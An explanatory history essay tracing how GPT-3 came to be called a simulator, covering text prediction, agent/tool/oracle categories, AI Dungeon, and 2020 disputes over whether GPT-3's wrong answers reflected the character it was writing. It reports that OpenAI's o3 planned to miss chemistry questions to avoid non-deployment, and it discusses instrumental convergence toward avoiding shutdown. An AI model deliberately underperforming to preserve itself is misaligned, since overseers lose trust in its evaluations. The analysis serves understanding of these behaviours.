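# How GPT-3 came to be described as a simulator, 2019–2022

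## Text prediction, and the categories agent, tool, oracle and genie

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. The AI company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began letting outsiders use it that summer. By then people had been generating text with its predecessor, GPT-2, for more than a year. Some who spent long hours doing this came to think the model could write any number of characters, each with beliefs and aims, while having no aims of its own. In September 2022 an essay on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, named this view by calling GPT a simulator.

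"Simulator" was an alternative to the categories that writers on AI risk had long used for future machines, chiefly agent, tool, oracle and genie. They had settled on these categories before any text predictor was capable enough to be worth debating.

### How a text predictor writes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The 2022 essay illustrates the training with the sentence "The answer is a question". If each word counts as one token, that sentence supplies four exercises:

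| Context | Token to predict |
|---|---|
| The | answer |
| The answer | is |
| The answer is | a |
| The answer is a | question |

The text needs no labels because it already contains the answers. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it would give the actual next token. Log loss measures the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the data, and the 2022 essay starts its argument from this fact.

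A trained model outputs a list of probabilities, not text. To get text, a separate program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. After "The answer is a", it might draw "question", "lie" or "number". The program adds the drawn token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a rollout, a passage of any length the user wants. The loop can continue indefinitely because each new token leaves the model with the same task it was trained on, predicting the next token of a text.

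Because the draws are random, two rollouts from the same prompt (the text that a user supplies for the model to continue) can differ from the third word on and become different stories, so any single output is one of many possible outputs.

Users control the randomness with a setting called temperature, written *T*. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

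*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of *T* = 1 these stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program picks the first token nearly four times in five. At *T* = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and it picks the third token about one time in five. As *T* approaches zero the program picks the likeliest token every time, which tends to give flat and repetitive prose. At high temperatures the text drifts towards nonsense.

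### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The pages came from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had voted up, so the text mixed news, fiction, reviews, arguments and technical notes. GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92. The model also picked up some ability to summarise, translate and answer questions, though well below the level of specialised systems.

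The company called the model "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content of whatever text it had to continue. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model often did badly on technical subjects. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, and released a much smaller version. It released a model with 345 million parameters in May 2019 and one about half the full size in August. The complete GPT-2 came out on 5 November, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) described it as the last release in the series. Anyone with suitable hardware could then download it and run it at home.

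GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never released the model itself to the public. On 11 June 2020 the company announced an API, which it described as "text in, text out" (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's program sent a prompt to OpenAI's computers and received a continuation meant to match the prompt's pattern. OpenAI gave several reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run something so large, and the company could cut off people who abused it.

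Access to GPT-3 began as a private beta, which was to be free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). In July, when *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* appeared, OpenAI was still admitting selected applicants a few at a time. By 22 September it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Many people who held opinions on GPT-3 that summer must have formed them from samples that early users had chosen to post.

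GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020 were base models, trained only to predict text, so they did not answer questions as reliably as the assistants of 2026 do. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "Paris", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since on the web a line like that often belongs to a quiz. To get an answer reliably, a user had to write a text that the answer would naturally continue. One way was a few-shot prompt, which gives several solved examples before the real question. A 0-shot prompt has no examples and relies on the wording alone.

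The later assistants start as base models and then go through further training, most famously reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read several replies to one prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these judgments to train a second model that predicts how much a person would like a given reply, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well with it. After enough of this training, the language model responds to a bare question by answering it, in much the same voice each time. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI offered customers a version of learning from human feedback as an option, but the voice of the model most early users had depended almost entirely on the prompt.

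### Bostrom's castes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known list of possible forms for advanced AI, which he called castes, in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, gives his definitions of three of them. A reader quotes his definition of the fourth, the tool, in the discussion under the next instalment, *Superintelligence 16*. Some of the examples below come from Bostrom, and others from people who were arguing about the same terms.

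| Caste | Definition | Present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Does nothing but answer questions | A pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | An industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives | An automated trading system |
| Tool | Not designed to behave in a goal-directed way | Google Maps |

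"Agent" is the broader term. An agent chooses its actions to further a goal, and a sovereign is an agent that no one controls. A genie is normally an agent too. An oracle might be a plain tool that outputs answers, or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. *Superintelligence 15* proposes replacing these categories with two scales, one for how far a system acts on its own preferences and one for how much control people keep over what it does. The categories don't map neatly onto the scales. Tools fit in two places, because some could run unsupervised. One can imagine a machine that turns scientific papers into popular books all day with no supervision and no goal.

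The examples are also hard to classify. A member of the reading group called satellite navigation for drivers a genie, but Google Maps, which does nearly the same job, is the stock example of a tool.

Bostrom put limited weight on the boundaries between the castes. Each could more or less imitate the others (an oracle that can answer any question can be asked for the blueprint of a sovereign), so he treated them as different approaches to controlling a powerful system, with much the same abilities in the end. He did not find it obvious which was safest, but he was particularly suspicious of tools. According to the reading group, he assumed that a powerful tool would work by searching through a huge number of possible solutions, and he thought that a strong enough search would behave much like a system pursuing a goal, with similar dangers.

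### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on tool AI, 2012

The tool category had entered the discussion two years before the book. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend donations to the institute, a small organization devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. The institute planned to work out how to give a very powerful machine a goal that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought this extremely risky even if the theory looked airtight, and complained that the institute had ignored an alternative.

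Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can take the route, change the settings or close the window. Karnofsky reduced the difference between this and an agent to two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from the available data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely consequences and the runners-up. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. The resulting program has no motive to deceive anyone, and Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that such a program wants something.

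He distinguished his proposed tool from the oracles that the institute had discussed, which he read as agents locked in a box, because a tool would not need a box. He also thought that tools should be the default expectation for advanced AI, because practically all existing software already worked as a tool or could easily do so. He suggested that a powerful tool might even help people work out how to give an agent safe goals. He answered the objection that competitors racing for power would build agents anyway by saying that such people would be unlikely to stop to apply the institute's theory either.

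Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had seen a draft and conceded that the institute had never clearly answered the point about tools in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, then answered it in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He mainly argued that a tool's apparent safety comes from the English words used to describe it. "Show the user a plan" sounds harmless, but somebody has to turn the phrase into a program, and Yudkowsky identified four parts of Karnofsky's sketch that nobody knew how to program: working out what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan to a human.

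Yudkowsky pressed hardest on the machine's explanation of its advice. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions, and people may have no way of checking a superhuman planner's account of why a certain stretch of DNA will yield a cure. The designers would therefore require that the user understand the plan, and the machine would then be choosing what to tell people by its effect on them. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the machine truthfully replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. This meets the request by ending the disease at no cost. He called the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English".

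In his reply, Yudkowsky also disputed the evidence from ordinary software. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers leave a human in the loop when the benefits of human advice outweigh the drawbacks, which is often not the case.

Yudkowsky had the stronger case on that last question. *Superintelligence 16* also notes that if people are slow and scarce compared with machines, the machines' owners will want to automate the decisions too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still allows that a system could in theory answer questions at a superhuman level without pursuing goals, but expects the most consequential systems to be fully autonomous agents. It also defines agents differently than Karnofsky would have, counting a language model that answers questions as an agent, with text as its only kind of action, once it interacts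 with a world that persists between its answers.

The 2012 exchange is harder to judge on the main question, because both men had in mind a machine built around ranking possible actions by how well they serve a given goal. Karnofsky wanted to stop the machine before it carried out an action, and Yudkowsky thought the problem had already arisen by then. It is not obvious that either of them was discussing programs that rank the possible next words of a text by likelihood.

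### Why everyone expected agents

The practical reasons for picturing advanced AI as an agent grew stronger in the 2010s, when reinforcement learning produced some of the decade's most striking results. In this method, a program acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more frequent. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, learned partly in this way and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In April 2019, two months after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 with a program that had learned by playing against itself. Such training produces a program close to the textbook agent, because it chooses moves for their effects and has learned to increase a quantity that can be written down.

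Theory also gave the people most worried about AI good reason to study agents first. A system that pursues almost any goal with enough skill has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, and it applies to agents. Companies seemed likely to build agents too, because a machine that gets things done is worth a lot. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute's literature took it for granted that AI would be an agent, and for most of the following decade the leading laboratories' work gave people little reason to drop that assumption.

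Language modelling was a minor area by comparison. Researchers valued better models mainly as components for speech recognition and translation, and hardly anyone discussed in print what an extremely good text predictor would be like.

GPT-3, the most capable general system that outsiders could try at the time, only predicted text. Like a tool, it did nothing until somebody sent it text. Given a list of solved questions, it supplied the next answer, like an oracle, and with the right wording it would carry out a request, like a genie. Given the opening of a story about a general, it would write the general's plans for winning the war. Its makers had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks, so it was unclear which of the categories, if any, fit it.

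## AI Dungeon: a text adventure run by GPT-2 and GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, people still waiting for access to OpenAI's API could try GPT-3 by playing the game AI Dungeon. It looked like the text adventures of the 1980s, in which the computer describes a place, the player types a short command such as "open the door", and the computer describes what happens. In AI Dungeon a language model wrote the results, so players could type anything, not only the commands a programmer had foreseen.

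### From a hackathon to GPT-3

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version at a hackathon in March 2019. He had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons and wanted to see whether GPT-2 could act as the dungeon master, the player who describes the world and decides the results of the other players' actions. The game went online that spring. Walton later said this was in May, but *2019*, from the text-game history 50 Years of Text Games, gives the date as 15 April.

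This version ran on the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), Walton wrote the opening sentences and the action verbs by hand, and the model generated the rest, including a menu of actions for the player. Little of the model's text made sense. One menu from an early session included an option to attack the narrator with a slice of bread. A couple of thousand people played this version.

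When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, Walton put it into the game, replaced the menu with an empty text box, and released it on 5 December as AI Dungeon 2. The game ran on Google Colab, a free service that runs research code on Google's computers. Each new session copied the five-gigabyte model between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents. A laboratory at Walton's university was paying, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game down until fans had arranged a way to share the file among themselves. About 100,000 people played in the first week. Web and phone versions followed within the month, and Walton and his brother Alan founded a company, Latitude, to run them. By August 2020 the game had more than a million players a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020).

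Latitude added GPT-3 to AI Dungeon in July 2020. Paying subscribers got a version called Dragon, and free players got a smaller GPT-3 model called Griffin. In *Dragon Model Upgrade*, the post announcing the change, Walton described finding a magic book in one of his own games and reading long passages of it as the model invented a theory of magic. He admitted that the sample "may be slightly cherry picked", but said that this level of coherence was normal for Dragon and lasted for hundreds of actions.

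### How a turn worked

Both versions used a modified form of OpenAI's model. Walton fine-tuned GPT-2, which means he continued its training, on about 30 megabytes of stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateur writers post branching adventures. He picked stories that address the reader as "you". This was less than a thousandth of the text OpenAI had used, but it was enough to teach the model a format. The instructions in AIDungeon, the code he published, show this format. A story opens with a line such as "You are a survivor living in some place". Each action then appears on its own line after a ">" sign, and the result follows on the next line. After training on enough of these stories, the model would follow a line beginning "> You" with a consequence.

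In a session shown in *50 Years of Text Games*, the player is a wizard who has come to a ruin to find a spellbook, but fire has destroyed the book. The player types "search for another book". The game rewrites this in the second person, as "> You search for another book.", and adds the line to the end of the story.

Next the program assembles the prompt. Language models can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the program keeps only the recent part of the story. According to *Here Be Dragons*, Walton said that AI Dungeon 2 sent the model the original scene-setting text and the player's previous ten inputs. With GPT-3, he put the limit at roughly the last 1,000 tokens (perhaps 750 words), about half of what GPT-3 could read. Players could also pin facts, such as "you are a unicorn", which the program then included in every prompt.

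The model continues this text, and the program cleans up the output. In an interview with Harris (2020) for *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, Walton said that the program cut off unfinished sentences and deleted the marker that the model produces at the end of a document. He called repetition a big problem with GPT-2, so the program made words less likely once the model had used them. The player then reads that the wizard went back the next day and found a small book with an old leather cover, and types another action.

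Buttons also let the player replace the result with a new continuation from the same prompt, undo a turn, or edit the text. The text the player kept went into the next prompt, and the model had no record of the discarded versions.

The story text was the only record of the game. A conventional adventure stores the player's location and belongings in a database, and a door stays locked until the program changes an entry. In AI Dungeon, a sword stayed in the game only while the prompt mentioned it, and even then the next paragraph might contradict the prompt. One player read that somebody was standing to the left, typed "go right", and read that he was now walking right, towards that person. Latitude still runs AI Dungeon in 2026. It also runs a newer platform called Voyage, in which a model writes the narration and a separate program tracks health, belongings and relationships.

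### What players tried and what they noticed

Dragon required only a subscription, and Latitude offered the first week free. A player could also choose a "custom" game and write the opening, which didn't have to be an adventure. If a player wrote the start of an interview with Mahatma Gandhi, the model continued it, answering in something like Gandhi's manner and mentioning events from his life. People also staged conversations with psychologists and interviews about ethics. The GPT-2 version could already continue computer code, top-ten lists and how-to guides, though not always well, and with GPT-3 people tried harder tasks, including arithmetic. In early August 2020 a user told Walton that he was seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API. Another early player, who wrote online as janus, later built a special interface for GPT-3 and published the 2022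 essay "Simulators".

The characters depended heavily on the text around them. In the week AI Dungeon 2 came out, a player who was a knight in a dark forest met a dragon that introduced itself as Nolazir. The player greeted it in the style of an online chat, without the usual verb. The forest and the knight disappeared from the text, which became small talk between two unidentified speakers. A few lines later the player asked whether Nolazir was a dragon. The other speaker replied "I am not a dragon" and added that it had no idea what dragons looked like. This was an ordinary continuation of the last few lines, since people chatting online are usually human. It seems bizarre only if one thinks of Nolazir as a creature stored somewhere in the game.

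In December 2020 Latitude began adding bots to AI Dungeon that commented on each move and scored it. It made each bot by putting a different set of hidden worked examples before the player's text, and these examples unintentionally gave the bots personalities. AI Dungeon's *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes a game in which staff told several bots that they were writing a blog post about them. KillBot replied that it must exterminate, and gave no points. SuccessBot gave five points. SantaBot deducted two because the staff should have written a book. SantaBot was harsh because its original examples deducted points even for rescuing people, so Latitude softened it by adding an example that rewarded feeding orphans.

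Players also found that nearly any command worked. One typed "become president" and became president in the next line. In another game, roadside bandits handed over their sword because the player asked for it. A human dungeon master would have refused or called for a roll of the dice, but AI Dungeon added the player's command to the story as a statement, "> You become president", and the model wrote what came next. The fine-tuning stories probably made this worse, because writers of branching stories offer readers only the choices they have written an outcome for, so a choice usually works.

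Characters did sometimes resist the player. In a Dragon session, a guard behind a library door refused to let the player look for a book until the player had beaten him at chess. But no program kept track of a chessboard, and the player could have typed that he had won. Players could exploit the scoring bots in the same way. Those who kept typing that they had received 100,000 points eventually got scores of 100,000, because their lines sat in the prompt beside the hidden examples and worked as further examples. Latitude responded by capping the gain from any move at 20 points.

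Players could also lose control of the story. A player who typed "retire" got a paragraph about packing up and setting off for a cabin in the woods, followed by part of the end-of-document marker, which the program had failed to remove. Stories in the training data often end when the hero retires, so the model had ended this one. Other players complained that when they asked a character a question, their own character answered it.

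These observations fit the view that the model continues a text without favoring anyone in it, including the player. The game alone could not establish this, because its model had been fine-tuned on fiction, where new characters appear all the time. But OpenAI had called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" in February 2019, before Walton fine-tuned it, so at least part of the effect was already there.

### Why the game was a poor test of GPT-3

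On 2 August 2020 Walton warned people on Twitter against judging GPT-3 by his game. In the exchange that followed, he disclosed that GPT-2 wrote the first piece of text in a custom game and GPT-3 wrote the rest (Walton, 2020). Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API.

Walton added that this affected an extremely small number of requests and that basically the whole game ran on GPT-3. That was a fair answer for someone playing a long adventure, but anyone who wrote a question as a custom opening and judged the first reply was judging GPT-2. Playing on did not entirely solve the problem, because GPT-3 then had to continue from the weaker model's passage. A good predictor matches the quality of the text so far, so a foolish first answer from an invented expert might well have made the second more foolish too. One customer protested that he had bought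 the premium version specifically to get GPT-3, and Walton agreed to make the arrangement clearer.

He listed other differences in the same exchange. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and disabled certain tokens to improve the writing or make it safer. It also cut replies off at certain points and chose settings that suited a game. Players could not see most of this. A user had also asked whether the game added its own text before or around the player's input. Walton's reply did not address that, so the clear case of hidden text is the hidden examples behind the scoring bots, which came months later.

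Some of these choices could spoil a test without anyone noticing:

- **Solved examples dropped out.** A tester who opened with a few-shot prompt lost its examples once the story had grown by about 1,000 tokens, unless he had pinned them.
- **The penalty on repetition hurt exact work.** Code has to repeat the names of its variables, and the answer to a sum often contains digits from the question. If Dragon kept the penalty that Walton had used with GPT-2, it pushed the model away from correct answers of this kind.
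- **Questions became actions.** Anything a player typed as a command went into the prompt as something "you" did in a story, and in a story a wrong answer can be a perfectly good next line.

Some testers also used the wrong model, because they ran the free version or forgot to change the setting, and reported their results as GPT-3's. In later years the name Dragon no longer meant GPT-3, because Latitude moved it to a 17-billion-parameter model from another company, AI21.

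These handicaps mostly made GPT-3 look worse than it was, but the players' own habits often made it look better. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, raised the concern that people were having too much fun to notice how easily they could fool themselves. The game encouraged players to retry until they got something good. If GPT-3 answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, a player who tries five times has about an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.7⁵). If he posts only that one, his readers will think the model is reliable. People also shared interesting transcripts more often than dull ones, and others passed on the most interesting of those. The game did not save the discarded versions, so even an honest player could not publish all of them.

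Players were not always careful in describing their own contribution either. Near the start of *The Dragon Model*, an article about GPT-3 written with Dragon's help, Spurr-Chen writes that the current sentence is the last one written by hand, but admits in a note beside it that this is untrue.

One commenter under the LessWrong post thought that bad prompts were a larger source of error than picking the best samples. Picking the best samples might make a model that succeeds one time in a hundred appear to succeed every time, but a badly chosen prompt or setting could make a correct answer almost impossible for a model that would otherwise always give it. At a temperature of zero, for example, if the most likely token starts a wrong answer, the model will answer wrongly every time. People with API access could have the system generate several answers and keep the one the model rated most probable,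 which often helped with tricky questions. AI Dungeon didn't appear to offer this.

Both points are right, so successes and failures in AI Dungeon should be interpreted differently. A failure was weak evidence that GPT-3 couldn't solve a problem, since a dozen features of the game might have caused it. A success on a new problem that was hard to answer by luck showed that the model could solve it at least sometimes, even if the player had needed several tries. Another commenter took this approach, asking only whether GPT-3 had a non-negligible chance of solving new problems that seemed to need reasoning, and reporting how many retries each result had taken. This was sensible, but it didn't measure how often the model succeeded or rule out memorized answers. A third commenter suspected that GPT-3 got sums with short numbers right by using something like a stored table of answers, and wanted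 people to study its wrong answers to sums with longer numbers.

### The 2021 filter and responsibility for a scene

According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI said a new monitoring system had shown some players typing words that led the game to generate sexual scenes involving children, and it asked Latitude to act immediately. On 26 April 2021, Latitude switched on a filter without telling players beforehand. The filter also caught innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and Latitude planned to have people read the private stories it flagged. Players were angry about the false alarms and about strangers reading their private fiction, though few defended the scenes the filter was meant to stop.

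Latitude also banned players, assuming they were responsible for what appeared on the screen. That was often reasonable, since players could steer the story with what they typed and chose which scenes to publish. But players had complained since the game's first weeks about sexual material nobody had asked for, in one case after a player tried to mount a dragon to travel. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes a similar experience on the reporter's first try, and attributes most of the explicit detail to the model, even when a player had prompted it.

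Latitude's own training data was part of the explanation. Players searched the stories Latitude had used for fine-tuning and found unsafe material. In AI Dungeon's later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company says that it removed this material and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. It concedes that it had banned some players "for content they didn’t write".

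A single scene could draw on the player's last line, the amateur stories Latitude had collected without screening them properly, and the web pages OpenAI had trained the model on. Chance also played a part, because the same line could lead to an innocent paragraph on the next try. The player is clearly responsible for deliberately steering the story and for publishing the result, but is much harder to blame for one unlucky output, which they might have deleted a second later. An automatic filter that sees only the finished text can't easily tell deliberate steering from bad luck.

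Walton told *Utah Business* that makers of ordinary games start with nothing and have to program every possibility, but with AI "you start out with everything possible" and have to add constraints. Latitude ended the manual reading of stories in August 2021 and later moved to other suppliers of language models.

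## Did GPT-3 fail, or did the character it was writing? Two disputes of 2020

In July 2020 Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, used AI Dungeon to stage a lesson on balanced parentheses for a character called John. A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one, with none left over, so "( ) ( )" is balanced and "( ) (" is not. Checking a string requires only counting up one for each opening parenthesis and down one for each closing one. The string is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero.

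One reader of the transcript counted 18 right answers out of 32 from John, and random guessing would do at least that well about three times in ten. GPT-3 may have been unable to recognize balanced parentheses, but it was also writing a story about a pupil who found the subject hard, and pupils in such stories make mistakes.

The same month, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, published GPT-3's confident answers to nonsense questions, and an OpenAI employee got the model to reject such questions by rewriting the text that came before them. Both disputes were about what people could infer from a wrong answer.

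### John and the parentheses

Yudkowsky, who had argued with Karnofsky about tools in 2012, wrote on Twitter that the transcript might show the first case of an AI "pretending to be stupider than it is". He said that GPT-3 predicts how a text continues, rather than trying its hardest to make John clever, and that a person who had read John's earlier answers would hardly expect him to succeed next. He saw three possible explanations: GPT-3 might be unable to recognize balanced parentheses at all, it might be able to with a different prompt, or it might have computed the right answer but written John getting it wrong.

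He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could determine which of these had happened in that particular run, though he did not expect to pay. OpenAI would have needed a record of the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling, and a way to interpret the model's internal computation. He excluded the less interesting answer of showing that GPT-3 could not learn to balance parentheses of that difficulty despite many other attempts at prompting it.

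Several people on LessWrong objected to the word "pretending". Training pushes GPT-3 towards the most likely continuation, so if that was John failing, the model had done what it was trained to do. One commenter noted that deliberate pretence would mean producing a *less* likely continuation for the sake of some other goal. Nothing in the transcript suggested this. Breitman thought much of the effect came from the role-play. He wrote that GPT-3 would probably define "monotreme" correctly if prompted with the opening of a definition, but in a role-play it would predict that somebody's young nephew doesn't know the word.

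John's score of 18 out of 32 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a writer who knew the answers but wanted a confused pupil might produce it, and so might a writer who was guessing. Other parts of the transcript make it unlikely that GPT-3 was carefully portraying a confused pupil. The narration includes claims that John had answered every question correctly and that he had learned all of elementary mathematics in a week. Near the end, he missed a string whose answer he had already heard. GPT-3 had also written wrong corrections for the teacher, which Breitman edited out. If GPT-3 could solve the problems and was making errors only for John, the teacher should have been right far more often than he was.

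One LessWrong user went back to AI Dungeon to try to get better answers. The user questioned characters described as good at mathematics, but reported that they still "act pretty stupid". The user then tried an imaginary calculator that displayed BALANCED or UNBALANCED and an imaginary computer running Python, reasoning that a machine in a story has no reason to be stupid. The calculator did somewhat better than the people but still rejected "(A-B)^2 = A^2 - B^2", whose parentheses are balanced. When the user set up a mathematician writing out examples, GPT-3 filled the page with opening parentheses, each one making another more likely. The user concluded that GPT-3 was doing something close to autocomplete, not playing a stupid character.

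People who tested GPT-3 outside the game had mixed results. One commenter prompted it with a plain list of inputs and outputs, and it got four short strings right on the first attempt, which random guessing would do one time in sixteen. Another, with access to OpenAI's API, found that GPT-3 did very badly with parentheses on their own, though it could repair nested ones in code such as f(f(f(x))). He suspected that it had trouble counting. These attempts suggest a weak ability, enough for short strings and familiar code, that the story about John did not bring out. They give little support to the idea that GPT-3 had hidden expertise.

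Commenters also proposed better experiments. The API reported the probability GPT-3 gave to each token, so a tester could write one prompt about a clever person and another about a dull one, ask the same question in each, and compare the probabilities of the right answer. If the probabilities were similar, the character made no difference. A large gap would show that the character mattered, but the model might have applied a worse method after the second prompt. Another suggestion was to look for prompts that made GPT-3 answer true-or-false questions wrongly much more often than chance. Guessing gives about half right, so a model that wrote wrong answers nine times in ten would have to be using information about the right ones.

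Stronger evidence of deliberate failure came later, from models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported a run in which OpenAI's o3 model read that it might not be deployed if it scored too well on a chemistry test. Its written reasoning set out a plan to get some questions wrong, whereas GPT-3's transcript contained no such plan.

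### Could GPT-3 explain its own puns?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had asked a related question on 8 July in *How "honest" is GPT-3?* (abramdemski, 2020). He discussed a conversation in which Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher with early access to the API, asked the model for puns about cats. The model produced lines that were not puns, then explanations of them. According to one explanation, the line was funny because a reader could replace the word "fish" with "cats". Demski asked whether such an explanation had any connection with how the model had produced the line, or only imitated a person explaining a joke.

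He described three possibilities, ordered from least to most ability required. GPT-3 might be bad at making puns and separately bad at explaining them, with no knowledge shared between the two tasks. It might use the same poor understanding for both, in which case its explanations would be honest in a limited sense. Or it might understand puns well but explain them badly on purpose, because people often explain them badly. He guessed that the first was true. To check, he suggested training the model further on puns alone to see whether its explanations also improved. An improvement would show shared knowledge but would not prove honesty, since a deceptive model would also draw on what it knew.

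Gwern ran a simpler test. He wrote a prompt in which a student explains three puns very well, then had GPT-3 explain about twenty more jokes, some of which it made up. He concluded that it "fails abysmally", which was slightly harsh. One attempt at "Brick and Morty" correctly connected brick-and-mortar shops with the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, and for the old joke that a door is not a door when it is ajar, the model mentioned that a jar is a container. Most of the other explanations were hopeless. Gwern blamed the model's use of tokens, which give it little direct information about spelling or sound, however clever the character it is writing.

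Another reader thought that GPT-3 might talk nonsense because most conversations on the web labelled "Human" and "AI" came from older and worse programs. If GPT-3 was imitating those programs, prompts that mentioned an AI should have produced worse text, but Gwern answered that he had noticed no difference in quality between those prompts and others. He suspected that such conversations were rare online and outweighed by fiction, in which the AI speaks as well as anyone.

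### Nonsense questions and a changed prompt

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Lacker tested how close GPT-3 came to passing as human. He put his questions after the prompt OpenAI suggested for this purpose, which contained five factual questions with their answers, such as who won the World Series in 1995. GPT-3 did well on trivia and many common-sense questions, though it answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker then asked questions no one would normally ask. The model answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood the questions, it answered that it did.

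GPT-3 also named a president for years before the United States existed. It gave Queen Elizabeth I for 1600 and James I for 1620, which Lacker thought were good guesses in a way, since each then ruled something connected with America. He concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to call a question nonsense or say that it didn't know the answer.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the result depended on the text before the conversation. He wrote that GPT-3 was "not trying to be right" but was completing what it thought the AI in the text would do. Lacker's five examples came from a quiz in which every question has an answer and the person answering always gives one. Cammarata added an introduction describing a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and two sample nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected the nonsense.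 Lacker had warned that prompts can change the model's behavior drastically, and he linked to Cammarata's version in his post.

Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, he first checked how likely GPT-3 was to begin its answer in different ways. After the question about bonks, it gave "yo" a probability of 35.9 per cent and "A" 17.5 per cent. When Sabeti forced it to begin with "A", it wrote that a quoit has two bonks. The new prompt had only reduced the probability of the made-up answer.

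Sabeti then extended the prompt to thirteen solved examples, five of them nonsense, and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, a mistake people also make. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it wrongly rejected were questions nobody could answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

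GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, and Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones and the problem disappeared. GPT-3 still rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", because one of the nonsense examples mentioned Hawaii and rainbows. It had learned partly what nonsense is and partly which words appeared in the nonsense examples. It also accepted some odd but meaningful questions and answered them wrongly, saying that a person can walk to Mars and that a bulldozer fits in a breadbox. The changed prompt stopped GPT-3 from answering every question, but did not give it the common sense it lacked.

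### The argument, with two kinds of writer

The defence of GPT-3 in both disputes follows the same steps:

1. Training rewards GPT-3 for predicting the next token of a text, whoever wrote it and whether or not it is true.
2. The training data contains right and wrong answers from many kinds of writer, so a good prediction depends on who seems to be writing.
3. The model has only the prompt to go on in judging that.
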